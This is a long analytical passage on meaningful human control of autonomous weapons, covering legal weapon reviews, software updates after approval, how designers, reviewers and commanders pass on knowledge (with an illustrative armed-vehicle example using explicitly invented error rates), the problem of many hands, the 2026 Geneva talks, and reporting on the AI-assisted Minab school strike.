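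Some of these restrictions improve the reviewer's understanding more than others. Confining the weapon to a stable environment helps most, because he no longer has to predict how it would behave anywhere else. Restricting it to defence may help little, since a weapon that guards a base beside a busy road will meet civilian traffic all day. If a human must control every strike directly, the weapon is no longer autonomous. If "direct control" means only that an operator has a few seconds to veto each strike, the reviewer has returned the task of understanding the weapon to the operator, who is least able to do it.

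According to the ICRC's October 2025 position paper, a reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, which requires being able to anticipate how it will operate. The weapon must therefore be understandable, predictable and explainable. The ICRC points to a 2021 draft from the United Nations expert group, which called for "a full understanding of the weapons' capabilities and limitations" and sufficient confidence about their effects.

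This is close to a legal version of the knowledge part of the tracing condition. If every state applied it, at least one person would understand each weapon when it was approved. Taken literally, though, it could rule out many weapons that rely on neural networks, and not all states require so much. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, write that American reviewers mainly ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The reviewers also examine how the army proposes to use the weapon, and they may recommend training or rules of engagement. They could learn a good deal this way, but the three questions do not require them to understand how the weapon fails.

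Understanding an autonomous weapon well enough to review it is also expensive. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) warned that these reviews take significant technical and financial resources, and suggested that states share information to reduce the cost of testing. The review teams that the NGO Article 36 knew of in 2016 were small and consisted largely of lawyers. A ministry with two lawyers and no test range will have to trust much of what the manufacturer tells it, even though the law requires an independent judgement.

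### Software that changes after approval

At an American symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on his tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. An army facing this trick would want to update its software within hours. McKee and Colclough write that this raised the question of when such an update requires a new legal review. They see each side in Ukraine answering the other's inventions with its own, and they expect the same to happen with autonomous weapons.

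Buchan thinks that a modified weapon counts as "new", and so needs another review, only if the change is material. Lawyers would have to review software again if an army changed it from passively defending the army's own networks to pursuing attackers into theirs, but they would not have to review a drone again if engineers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Under a similar US Army rule, a modification invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The ICRC requires a new review when a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, including a change that results from machine learning.

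Others want lawyers involved throughout a weapon's development and use. Australia's 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, extends the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan names Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, who wrote on the usefulness of weapon reviews in 2023, among the scholars who favour this approach. Copeland divides the work into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and later check whether it remains lawful in service.

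The tanks with tyres show why the choice matters. Updated software that has learned to ignore tyres on a tank, or to expect them, may begin to attack lorries that are carrying tyres to a garage. An official in a hurry might well call the update minor, because the weapon's task is still to destroy tanks. But a few hundred new training images can alter a weapon's behaviour far more than a new engine would, so people can't judge the effect of an update by its size and have to test the weapon again. Strictly speaking, a clean test record from before the update applies only to the old version of the weapon.

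The small risks from software updates also add up. Suppose an army updates a weapon's software every week, and each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious new type of error. The chance of at least one such error in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If the reviewer approved the original version and nobody consulted him again because each update seemed minor, his understanding of the weapon would probably be wrong by the end of the year.

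Buchan may still be right about the law, since Article 36 applies to new weapons and it is a stretch to call a weapon new every week. But the tracing condition requires somebody to understand the weapon the army is actually using, and review across the life cycle is much more likely to achieve that. It can also catch changes outside the weapon. If civilians start buying surplus army lorries, the weapon will make more mistakes even though its software hasn't changed, and a rule that requires review only when the weapon changes would miss this.

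If lawyers need weeks for a proper review and engineers need hours for an update, continuous review will either delay the update or become a formality. McKee and Colclough call the US Army's central review office a single point of failure that cannot keep up. They suggest that lawyers attached to units could do a preliminary review, and that the central office could approve a basic system and leave modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war. They also suggest a streamlined board that could use AI to pick out the urgent cases.

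Lawyers nearer the front would hear about new tricks and failures sooner. But Buchan considers them the least equipped to review AI, because they may lack the technical knowledge and access to experts who have it. Reviewers at headquarters get better advice but hear about developments at the front later.

As a practical compromise, testers could run a fixed set of trials, including many civilian vehicles, after every update. They would send the weapon back for a full review whenever the results changed noticeably or the army moved it to new surroundings. Buchan's test of material change could work this way, provided that measured behaviour decides what is material. Other industries already do something similar. Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic compared weapon reviews with the regulation of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power. Their early findings suggested that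 weapon reviews would benefit from automatic follow-up and from procedures that trigger another review when new evidence of harm appears.

### Does the reviewer answer for the strike or for the advice?

To meet the ownership part of the tracing condition, a reviewer has to understand that others may rightly blame him for the kinds of effects a weapon he approves could have. For example, the weapon might destroy a bus four years later in a town he has never heard of, when he may have changed jobs or retired.

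The traditional view of the reviewer's role suggests that he need not think so. Copeland says the reviewer determines whether a weapon is capable of lawful use, while commanders and operators are responsible for its actual use. Australia's rules draw a similar line. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each AI system at every stage of its life, and requires a written record whenever this duty passes to somebody else. Its examples of such officials are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, and it treats lawyers as advisers whom these officials must consult. But the policy also makes every official accountable for his own contribution, even after the system moves to its next stage, so an Australian reviewer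 remains answerable at least for his advice.

A reviewer is sometimes responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, as well as for his bad advice. If he approved the weapon only for open desert, and an officer sent it into a town where it hit a bus, he can fairly say that he is not to blame. But if he approved it for towns without asking whether any of the tests had included a bus, his bad advice contributed to the deaths, and the passengers' families could rightly blame him for them, not just for careless paperwork. Similarly, an aircraft inspector is responsible for a crash caused by a crack she should have found, though not for one caused by a pilot flying into a mountain.

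So a reviewer can meet the ownership part in principle. On the strict reading, whether he does depends on what he believes about his job, and there are reasons for doubt. He answers a question about law, often in general terms, and may never hear how the weapon performed. If his review is classified, the families will probably never learn his name. His superiors can still hold him to account, but some of them may have wanted the weapon approved. States evidently see a problem here, since the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists the independence of reviewers among the themes that governments have raised.

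On the other hand, a lawyer who signs an opinion knows that somebody may later hold it against him, and he has more time to think than an operator or even most commanders. Institutions could strengthen this awareness at little expense by requiring him to write down which types of error he knew of and considered acceptable, and by sending him the report whenever the weapon hits something it should not have hit. These reports would also improve his knowledge.

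### Can reviews carry this much weight?

The campaign group Article 36 thinks that governments expect too much of reviews. In 2016 it pointed out that reviews have no international oversight body and no agreed standards. States with different legal traditions may therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon. Only a state that is considering an autonomous weapon will review it, and other states have no formal way to object. Lawyers who become involved only after a government has decided to buy the weapon are unlikely to question that decision. The group also considered it wrong to leave decisions about the future of warfare to small teams of officials.

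Its strongest objection is that existing law does not clearly specify how much human control a weapon needs, so a reviewer who worries that nobody will control a weapon may find no rule that allows him to reject it on that ground. In a later paper, Article 36 argued that states should create a separate legal obligation to ensure human control, which reviewers could then enforce. The ICRC similarly does not accept reviews as a substitute for new international limits, although it believes that rigorous reviews under existing law should already lead states to reject unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict others.

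Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concede that few states conduct reviews and that no standard method exists. They still consider reviews, if done properly, critical for keeping inherently unlawful weapons out of use and restricting weapons that cannot reliably comply with the law everywhere. Designers can refuse to deliver a weapon, and ministers can cancel one because it costs too much, but the reviewer's particular job is to stop a weapon on legal grounds before any soldier has it. The US Army requires a legal review before it fields any weapon, and an internal rule of the Australian Department of Defence requires one before a new or materially modified weapon enters service.

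These replies do not refute the critics, who mostly object to using reviews in place of international rules and are content for states to improve the reviews. But the replies do show that reviewers, unlike the other candidates, can prevent a bad outcome even when they do not understand the weapon, because they can refuse to approve it until the engineers have explained it. Reviewers therefore need to meet the knowledge part of the condition only for the weapons they approve.

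A reviewer's power to stop a weapon depends on national rules and on the people around the reviewer. A rule that every weapon must be reviewed does not by itself oblige the army to obey an unfavourable review. If a minister or general can set aside the reviewer's conclusion, or ask a more obliging lawyer for a second opinion, the reviewer can delay the weapon and record objections but cannot stop it.

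## Can understanding be passed along so that one person has enough?

A reviewer can learn a great deal by refusing to approve a weapon until the engineers have explained it, but this helps in the field only if the explanation also reaches the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where it doesn't. The programmers know what the weapon cannot do, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody intends to misuse it, but nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control and there is a responsibility gap.

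Both groups have understandable reasons for relying on others. A programmer who leaves tactics to officers is respecting their authority, and a commander who trusts a weapon that her army has tested and approved is relying on colleagues, as the airline pilot does. But a commander who overrates the weapon has no reason to ask for a warning, and the programmers have no reason to offer one if they think she has the matter under control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* puts knowledge of the weapon first among the components of control and requires it of both the operator and the commander. It lists ignorance of the system and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the ways this can fail.

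### Must one person hold both parts?

The case shows a lack of control only if the same person has to satisfy both parts of the condition, and the wording of the condition varies slightly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first require a proper moral understanding on the part of "one or more relevant human persons", which they immediately explain as meaning that at least one human agent satisfies both parts. Later they require at least one person who is "at the same time" in a position to understand the weapon and to understand that others may blame them. The natural reading is that "one or more" allows for several people who each satisfy both parts, not for several people who pool what they understand.

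The aim of preventing bad outcomes supports this reading. In the example, only the programmers are able to step in and only the commanders are motivated to, so nobody would. If different people could hold the two parts, this weapon would count as under control. So would almost any other, since most weapons have an engineer who knows many of their faults, and an army can always appoint an officer to take the blame.

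Sharing understanding can still help. During an operation, the anaesthetist knows what the drugs will do to the patient and the surgeon decides when to stop. Neither could do the other's job, but we still think the operation is under control, because they talk to each other and the surgeon knows enough to ask whether the patient can stand another hour. A commander with an engineer at her side could similarly ask how the weapon performs on wet gravel before deciding, and would then understand it well enough for that decision. Good communication can therefore give the person who decides the understanding she needs, but it doesn't justify leaving that understanding with someone else. It would not have helped the commanders in the example, who did not know there was anything to ask.

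Perhaps no single person needs to both understand and answer for every possible error. A head of testing might do so for faults in the software, and the commander for the choice of area. The condition's wording does not clearly allow this, since it refers to the system's capabilities and effects as a whole. But the arrangement would serve the aim of prevention as long as one of the two understood and answered for each possible error. The errors they would be most likely to miss come from a combination of the software and its surroundings, because nobody can foresee them without knowing about both.

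Knowledge is also easier to pass on than a sense of ownership. A designer can quickly tell a commander about a weakness, but she can't make someone feel answerable just by telling them they are. Since commanders are more likely to feel answerable already, it is usually easier to give them the knowledge than to give designers the sense of ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would work on both. In their discussion of partly automated cars, they recommend using psychological research to find out whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what the system requires of them, and changing training and licensing if they are not. An army could study its commanders in the same way before relying on them.

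### The armed vehicle

Buchan wants the legal review to inform commanders. He calls it a "dyadic process" because a good review would determine whether the law permits a weapon and tell commanders how to use it lawfully. The reviewer's conditions would become part of the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Buchan applies this even to systems that only advise humans. An Israeli system called Where's Daddy? tracks suspected fighters to their homes, and people then decide whether to attack. He argues that a review of it must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

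Buchan's example of an autonomous weapon is an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and attacks targets according to programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately when driving fast over unstable ground in bad weather. Buchan suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist, so that they deploy the vehicle only where its use would comply with the rule of distinction.

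Buchan gives no error rates, but invented ones show how much depends on whether the checklist arrives. Suppose the vehicle misidentifies its target in 0.5% of engagements on stable ground in good weather, and in 8% of engagements in all other conditions. Suppose also that 30% of its engagements take place in those other conditions. The overall rate is then:

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 8% = 0.35% + 2.4% = 2.75%

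This is five and a half times the rate in good conditions. Over 200 engagements, the army should expect five or six misidentifications instead of one, and about 87% of them would come from the 30% of engagements in poor conditions.

Everyone involved may still believe the rate is 0.5%, each for a different reason. The designers know both rates but assume the army will keep the vehicle on stable ground in good weather. The reviewer approved it only for those conditions and assumes commanders will respect the limit. The commander has heard that the vehicle errs once in 200 engagements and assumes this is true wherever she sends it.

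To work out the true rate, somebody has to know how badly the vehicle performs in poor conditions and how often it will meet them. The designers know its performance. The commander can estimate how often it will meet poor conditions from a map and a weather forecast. If she doesn't know about the 8%, at least one of two hand-overs has failed:

- **From the designers to the reviewer.** The designers report only the 0.5%, perhaps because the contract specified performance only in good conditions. The reviewer then has no reason to restrict the vehicle to them, and however clearly he writes to the commander, he will pass on the wrong figure.
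- **From the reviewer to the commander.** The reviewer knows both rates and sets the right limit, but it stays in his file or reaches her as a vague instruction to take care in adverse conditions.

An investigator could find out which hand-over failed by checking whether the reviewer's file contains the 8% figure. If it does, the reviewer's message to the commander was missing or inadequate, and better testing would not have helped. If both hand-overs succeeded and the commander sent the vehicle into a storm anyway, she knew the risk and cannot reasonably claim she was misled.

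Secrecy makes the hand-over to the commander harder, because an officer in the field may not have permission to read a classified review. Buchan cites a 2023 meeting at which several experts wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which reviewers had examined a weapon, including the expected threats and command arrangements. A single page with the two error rates and the conditions to which they apply would be enough for a commander, and it might be easier to declassify than the whole legal opinion.

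The commander's staff could also tell the designers and the reviewer that nearly a third of engagements would take place in rain or on rough ground. The designers and the reviewer would then see at once that 0.5% was the wrong figure for the mission. The reviewer could withhold approval, or the designers could train the software on pictures taken in the rain.

### What a checklist, a display or a lock would change

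There are at least three ways to keep the vehicle out of conditions in which it performs badly. A checklist makes the commander consider the ground, speed and weather before launch. A display warns people when conditions worsen during the mission. A technical lock stops the gun from firing when conditions are outside the approved limits.

Suppose the army plans 200 engagements, 60 of them in poor conditions. With a checklist, the commander calls off 40 of those 60. With a display as well, somebody stops half of the remaining 20. A lock on its own detects poor conditions 95% of the time, so it lets through 3 of the 60. These figures are also invented:

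| Measure | Engagements in good conditions | Engagements in poor conditions | Expected misidentifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Checklist | 140 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Checklist and display | 140 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Lock | 140 | 3 | 0.9 |

Whether a checklist works this well depends on what is on it. If it has only the question "Is the ground stable?", a commander under pressure may tick the box for a track that is only a little muddy. If it also includes the fact that errors are sixteen times as common off stable ground or in bad weather, she knows why the question matters and can weigh the risk. The question restricts what she does, but only the error rates help her meet the knowledge part of the condition.

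A checklist also goes out of date when conditions change, for example when it starts to rain, and a display can help with this. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) sets out four properties that any AI system should have if people are to control it. Its examples are automated cars and hiring software rather than weapons, but the properties fit the vehicle well. One is that the humans and the machine should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities and limits. In the paper's example of a mismatch, a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

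A screen that shows only "system ready" could cause a similar mismatch. The software may display "ready" when the engine and gun are working, while the commander may take it to mean that the vehicle can tell a farmer from a soldier. A better screen would show the current speed, slope and weather beside the approved limits, and the expected error rate for those conditions. Any warning also has to come early enough for the operator to act on it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver little ability to reach safety. An operator watching the vehicle's screen could be in the same position.

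The lock corresponds to another of their properties, that the system should have an explicitly defined domain of use and stay inside it. They suggest borrowing from aviation, where geofencing keeps a drone within boundaries on a map and envelope protection stops a pilot from giving commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits. The vehicle's designers could likewise cap its speed and disable the gun whenever its sensors detect heavy rain or a steep slope. Buchan quotes a similar idea from the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who says that a reviewer may allow a weapon only with specific instructions or with "construction changes that make certain uses impossible".

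A lock reduces how much anyone has to know. If it worked perfectly, the rate would be 0.5% wherever the gun could fire, and the commander's belief would be true. She would still need to know about the lock, or she might rely on the vehicle to guard a camp and discover in a storm that it will not shoot. Soldiers who have had this experience will ask for an override, and whoever uses it needs to know about the 8%. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves want humans to be able to decide when a system should leave its domain. They also consider moral limits the hardest to enforce. Sensors can measure rain but cannot reliably determine whether the people on the road are likely to be refugees.

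Drawing on earlier research on human-machine systems, they add that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. A commander who is allowed to send the vehicle into a storm, but cannot judge what it will do there, has more authority than ability. A checklist or display corrects this by increasing her ability, and a lock by reducing her authority. The checklist and display therefore do more to satisfy the tracing condition, but the lock is probably safer when there has been no time to train the officers.

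### Bringing designers and users together earlier

All these measures pass on knowledge after the designers have finished. Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* for connecting the people involved much earlier. He distinguishes two levels at which humans control a weapon. At the operational level, planners decide on targets, weapons and acceptable risks. At the design level, engineers determine how the weapon will respond to human reasons.

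Umbrello's account of the operational level relies on a case from Merel Ekelhof. A pilot attacks a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot cannot see the compound and relies on the aircraft's systems and on checks that other people made during planning. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, which then guide themselves to the target by satellite. Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control is not very meaningful, even though a human is present throughout, and that we should look for control in the organisation that planned the attack.

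Planning alone is not enough for an autonomous weapon, because planners who do not understand it are choosing an opaque tool. Designers also need to know how the army plans its missions, or they cannot make the weapon suit them. Umbrello therefore wants the experts who plan operations to join the design teams. A planner on the vehicle's team could have told the engineers early on that patrols continue through the winter, so they would have known that good-weather tests were not enough. She would also have returned to headquarters knowing about the 8%, without anyone having to write it down.

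This would probably be the most effective hand-over, since people who work together can ask each other questions that no form includes. But it could easily fail, because the planner may have moved to another post by the time the vehicle enters service, and the officer who deploys it may never meet her. Everyone who was not on the team would still need written error rates.

Umbrello also treats the military itself as an agent that can have control over its operations. This fits how armies work, but it makes the tracing condition too easy to meet. An army can have the error rates in its archives and a good weather forecast at its headquarters without any officer having put them together. Umbrello also accepts that his approach faces greater difficulty with ground weapons, because situations on the ground change quickly and prior planning may not be enough for control. Buchan's vehicle is one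 such weapon. For these cases Umbrello relies more on design, and suggests making the weapon as responsive as possible to the intentions of the commander on the spot.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a way to record who understood what. Their last property requires explicit links between what the machine does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. A forward link exists if everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system is aware at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link exists if investigators can readily trace any consequence back to the human decisions that led to it. For this, people would have to log all the relevant decisions about design, policy and use.

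Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say these links may be more demanding than the 2018 tracing condition. They clearly are in one respect, because a forward link requires awareness from everyone who makes a morally significant decision, while one person can satisfy the original condition. The programmers in the split case would not meet this requirement, because they regarded the weapon's use as somebody else's responsibility. But people could conscientiously sign a log for every decision even if none of them knew how the vehicle performs in the rain. The links mainly secure the ownership part of the condition, and the requirement of compatible representations would have to secure the knowledge part. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim only that a system completely without one of their four properties is not under control, not that the four are sufficient for control.

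Reports from the field can correct a hand-over that failed before deployment. Around 2020, Dutch forces reported each use of a weapon, and the report went through the military police to the public prosecutor. Such reports would reveal the vehicle's weakness only if the vehicle recorded its speed, the ground and the weather, somebody could interpret the record, and somebody was obliged to send it to the designers and the reviewer. Dutch experience suggests that lessons from the field can easily go unused. The government also evaluated each mission for parliament, but the findings often did not influence the mandate for the next one, partly because the United Nations or NATO wrote the mandates. Even a well-run reporting system would probably need several wrongful strikes to establish a pattern that the designers already knew about from their tests.

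### Does the law already join the layers?

Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, argues that existing international law is mostly sufficient, because it already regulates everyone who controls an autonomous weapon. He describes four layers of control around the weapon:

- Political control concerns decisions about using autonomous weapons in an armed conflict.
- Procurement control concerns reviewing a weapon and approving it for particular situations.
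- Technical control concerns how it should recognise targets and civilians.
- Tactical control concerns how people use it in an attack.

Hughes argues that if the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon can do only what the law permits. He rejects "meaningful human control" as a standard because he takes it to require humans to make all the key decisions at the time of the attack. He objects that existing law does not require this and that such a rule would prohibit artillery shells and some missiles, which nobody can control after launch. These are good objections to requiring a human decision just before each attack, but the tracing condition does not require one.

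The vehicle example shows how much Hughes's argument depends on communication between the layers. If the commander has never heard of the reviewer's limit, the vehicle will still misidentify 2.75% of its targets, even if the ministers authorised the mission properly, the engineers met their specification, the reviewer set a sensible limit, and she chose an area with a lawful military purpose. Hughes can answer that she misapplied the law, since she must do everything feasible to verify targets and could have asked for the conditions of use. That is fair if she had reason to ask, but it means that the layers work only where the hand-overs between them have succeeded, so the law cannot replace those hand-overs.

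Hughes also argues that an autonomous weapon's overall activities are predictable even if its individual actions are not. This is foresight of kind, and it is possible with the vehicle. Anyone who knows both error rates and the weather can predict roughly how many mistakes it will make in a season, but someone who knows only one of the rates will confidently make a badly wrong prediction.

### What the American directive requires

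The United States has had a policy on these weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. The revised directive required designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its provisions dealt with the passage of knowledge from designers to users:

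- Testers had to examine weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls readily and see the status of the system.
- The armed services had to provide training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understood what the weapon's autonomy could and could not do in realistic conditions.
- A weapon had to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions.

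These provisions would require tests of Buchan's vehicle in the rain, training that covers the results, a clear display, and something like a lock. The duty to train commanders is especially close to the knowledge part of the tracing condition. Senior officials also had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so they could ask twice whether the training existed. The deputy secretary could waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

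The directive did not specify how much judgement is "appropriate" or what error rate is acceptable, so two services could train their officers to very different standards and both claim to comply. The department can also revise the directive without asking Congress, because it is an internal policy. A waiver is most likely when the army is in a hurry, which is also when a commander is least likely to have experience with the weapon.

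### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft from the convention's expert group would require a new legal review after significant modifications to a weapon. These reviews would keep the reviewer's knowledge up to date, but they would help the commander only if somebody told her what they had found.

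The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The week before, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one. But the conference decides by consensus, so even a large majority could not start negotiations.

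*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the Geneva talks. States decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. A later meeting could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but Løvold thinks the wording leaves room for further delay. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

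For now, the hand-overs depend on national rules and on general law that states wrote with other weapons in mind. An older provision, Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, could help. Buchan points out that it requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. An adviser could bring the reviewer's conditions, and the error rates behind them, to the meeting where the commander plans the mission. But the adviser must have received them first, and Article 36 does not mention telling a weapon's users what its review found.

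## Does sharing control among them bring back the problem of many hands?

If designers, legal reviewers and commanders pass on what they know, more people will understand the weapon, but each will still have contributed only a part to any strike. It is often hard to hold individuals responsible for something many people brought about together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

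### Difficult to trace, or nobody to blame?

Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected two common solutions. One makes the person at the top answer for everything, even decisions she had no part in. The other spreads responsibility over the whole organisation, which treats an official who objected to the policy like one who pushed it through. He preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In his view, an official does not escape responsibility merely because somebody else would have done the same in her place.

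The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, missing mechanical safety devices and error messages that hospital staff could not interpret. Nissenbaum did not conclude that nobody was to blame because many people had contributed. She warned that if people stop looking for those at fault whenever a case is complicated, they will come to accept accidents for which nobody answers. She also criticised blaming the computer and treating software bugs as inevitable.

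Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later gave a stricter definition, using climate change as their example. They say a problem of many hands exists when a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members individually meets the conditions for responsibility. If even one member meets them, there is no problem of many hands by this definition.

People also use the phrase "problem of many hands" when they cannot find out who did what, perhaps because an organisation keeps poor records or refuses to publish them. A complete record would solve that problem, but sometimes everyone knows who did what and each contribution still seems too small or too innocent to blame. Suppose a weapon destroys a school minibus in a village. A contractor had mislabelled 20 of the two million images used to train the weapon's software. An engineer had chosen a confidence threshold that performed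 well in tests. A reviewer had approved the weapon for use outside "heavily built-up areas", and a commander had reasonably judged that the village, which had forty houses, was not one. Investigators could establish all of this and still find that nobody had acted badly.

### Why looking beyond the operator invites the problem

Investigators can usually find the one person who operated a weapon, but the tracing condition extends the search to everyone involved in its design or use, who may number in the hundreds. Suppose each candidate has an independent 20% chance of meeting both parts of the condition. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one qualifies is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though widening the search doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the weapon.

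That calculation assumes people try as hard in a group of ten as they would alone. If each relies on the other nine and her chance of qualifying falls to 2%, the chance that at least one qualifies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The army would then have been slightly better off with a single candidate who knew she was the only one.

Relying on others is often reasonable, but each person's trust is justified only if somebody else has done the checking. Rank does not solve this problem because, as the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard point out, information tends to lose detail as it moves up a chain of command. The officers with the most authority may therefore know the least about how a weapon behaves in a particular place. Taddeo and Blanchard regard this as a practical problem that armies could in principle fix.

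Sharing a task may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, review psychological research on this. Psychologists can measure people's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People perceive this interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily. In a 2018 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, the sense of agency fell both in people who gave orders and in people who carried them out. The subordinates felt less responsible, but the commanders did not feel correspondingly more responsible.

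Oimann and Salatino also cite more encouraging evidence that people giving orders rated themselves as more responsible when they commanded a robot than when they commanded a human. Such ratings may partly reflect what people think they ought to say, which is one reason psychologists also use the time estimates. Laboratory volunteers also lack an officer's years of practice in answering for other people's actions. The experiments are a reason to check whether commanders feel responsible, but they do not show that experienced commanders fail to.

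### Is "at least one person" too weak?

Suppose a junior test engineer has worked on a drone for two years. She knows it well enough to meet the knowledge part of the tracing condition, and she believes that others could rightly blame her for a wrongful strike. But she has no say in whether her company delivers the drone, and the army has never heard of her. Read literally, the condition requires only one such person, so the drone would satisfy it even if none of the officers who used the drone knew its weaknesses.

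Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the engineer does not meet the ownership part. She has to understand that others may *rightly* blame her, and she can understand this only if it is true. If she could have done nothing to prevent the strike, blaming her would be wrong, so her belief is mistaken, however conscientious she is. On this reading, the condition already requires some power over the outcome.

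This reading is sensible, but it excludes only people with no power at all. The engineer could have refused to sign a test report, written to the defence ministry or spoken to a journalist. A severe judge might blame her for not trying, even though she would probably have lost her job without stopping the drone, and she would then qualify. The army could truthfully say that somebody understood the weapon, and the blame would fall on her, the person least able to stop it, while the officers and executives who had the power to do so pleaded ignorance.

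Requiring every person who makes a morally significant decision to understand the weapon fully would be too strict, because one ill-informed purchasing official would put an otherwise well-run weapon outside human control. It would be better to require that, for each main kind of error, somebody who understands it and answers for it also has the authority to prevent it, for example by halting deliveries or cancelling the mission. The test engineer would not qualify. This requirement goes beyond what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote, but it fits their aim of preventing bad outcomes.

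### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

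In this attack, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. People decided what to strike, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The case is still relevant because many people and organisations contributed to the decision, as they would with an autonomous weapon.

Most of what the public knows comes from journalists' anonymous sources. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed the site as a Guard facility. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. EconoTimes, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Maven then recommended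 the site for attack and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent working on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

Some people knew the data were unreliable. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to find targets at the start of the war. The Turkish news site Harici reported that a senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list.

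The companies involved said little that would establish their part in the strike. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Amodei had earlier defended his company's limits by citing its knowledge of Claude's failure modes. A developer may know in general how its model fails but not know whether anyone used it in a particular attack.

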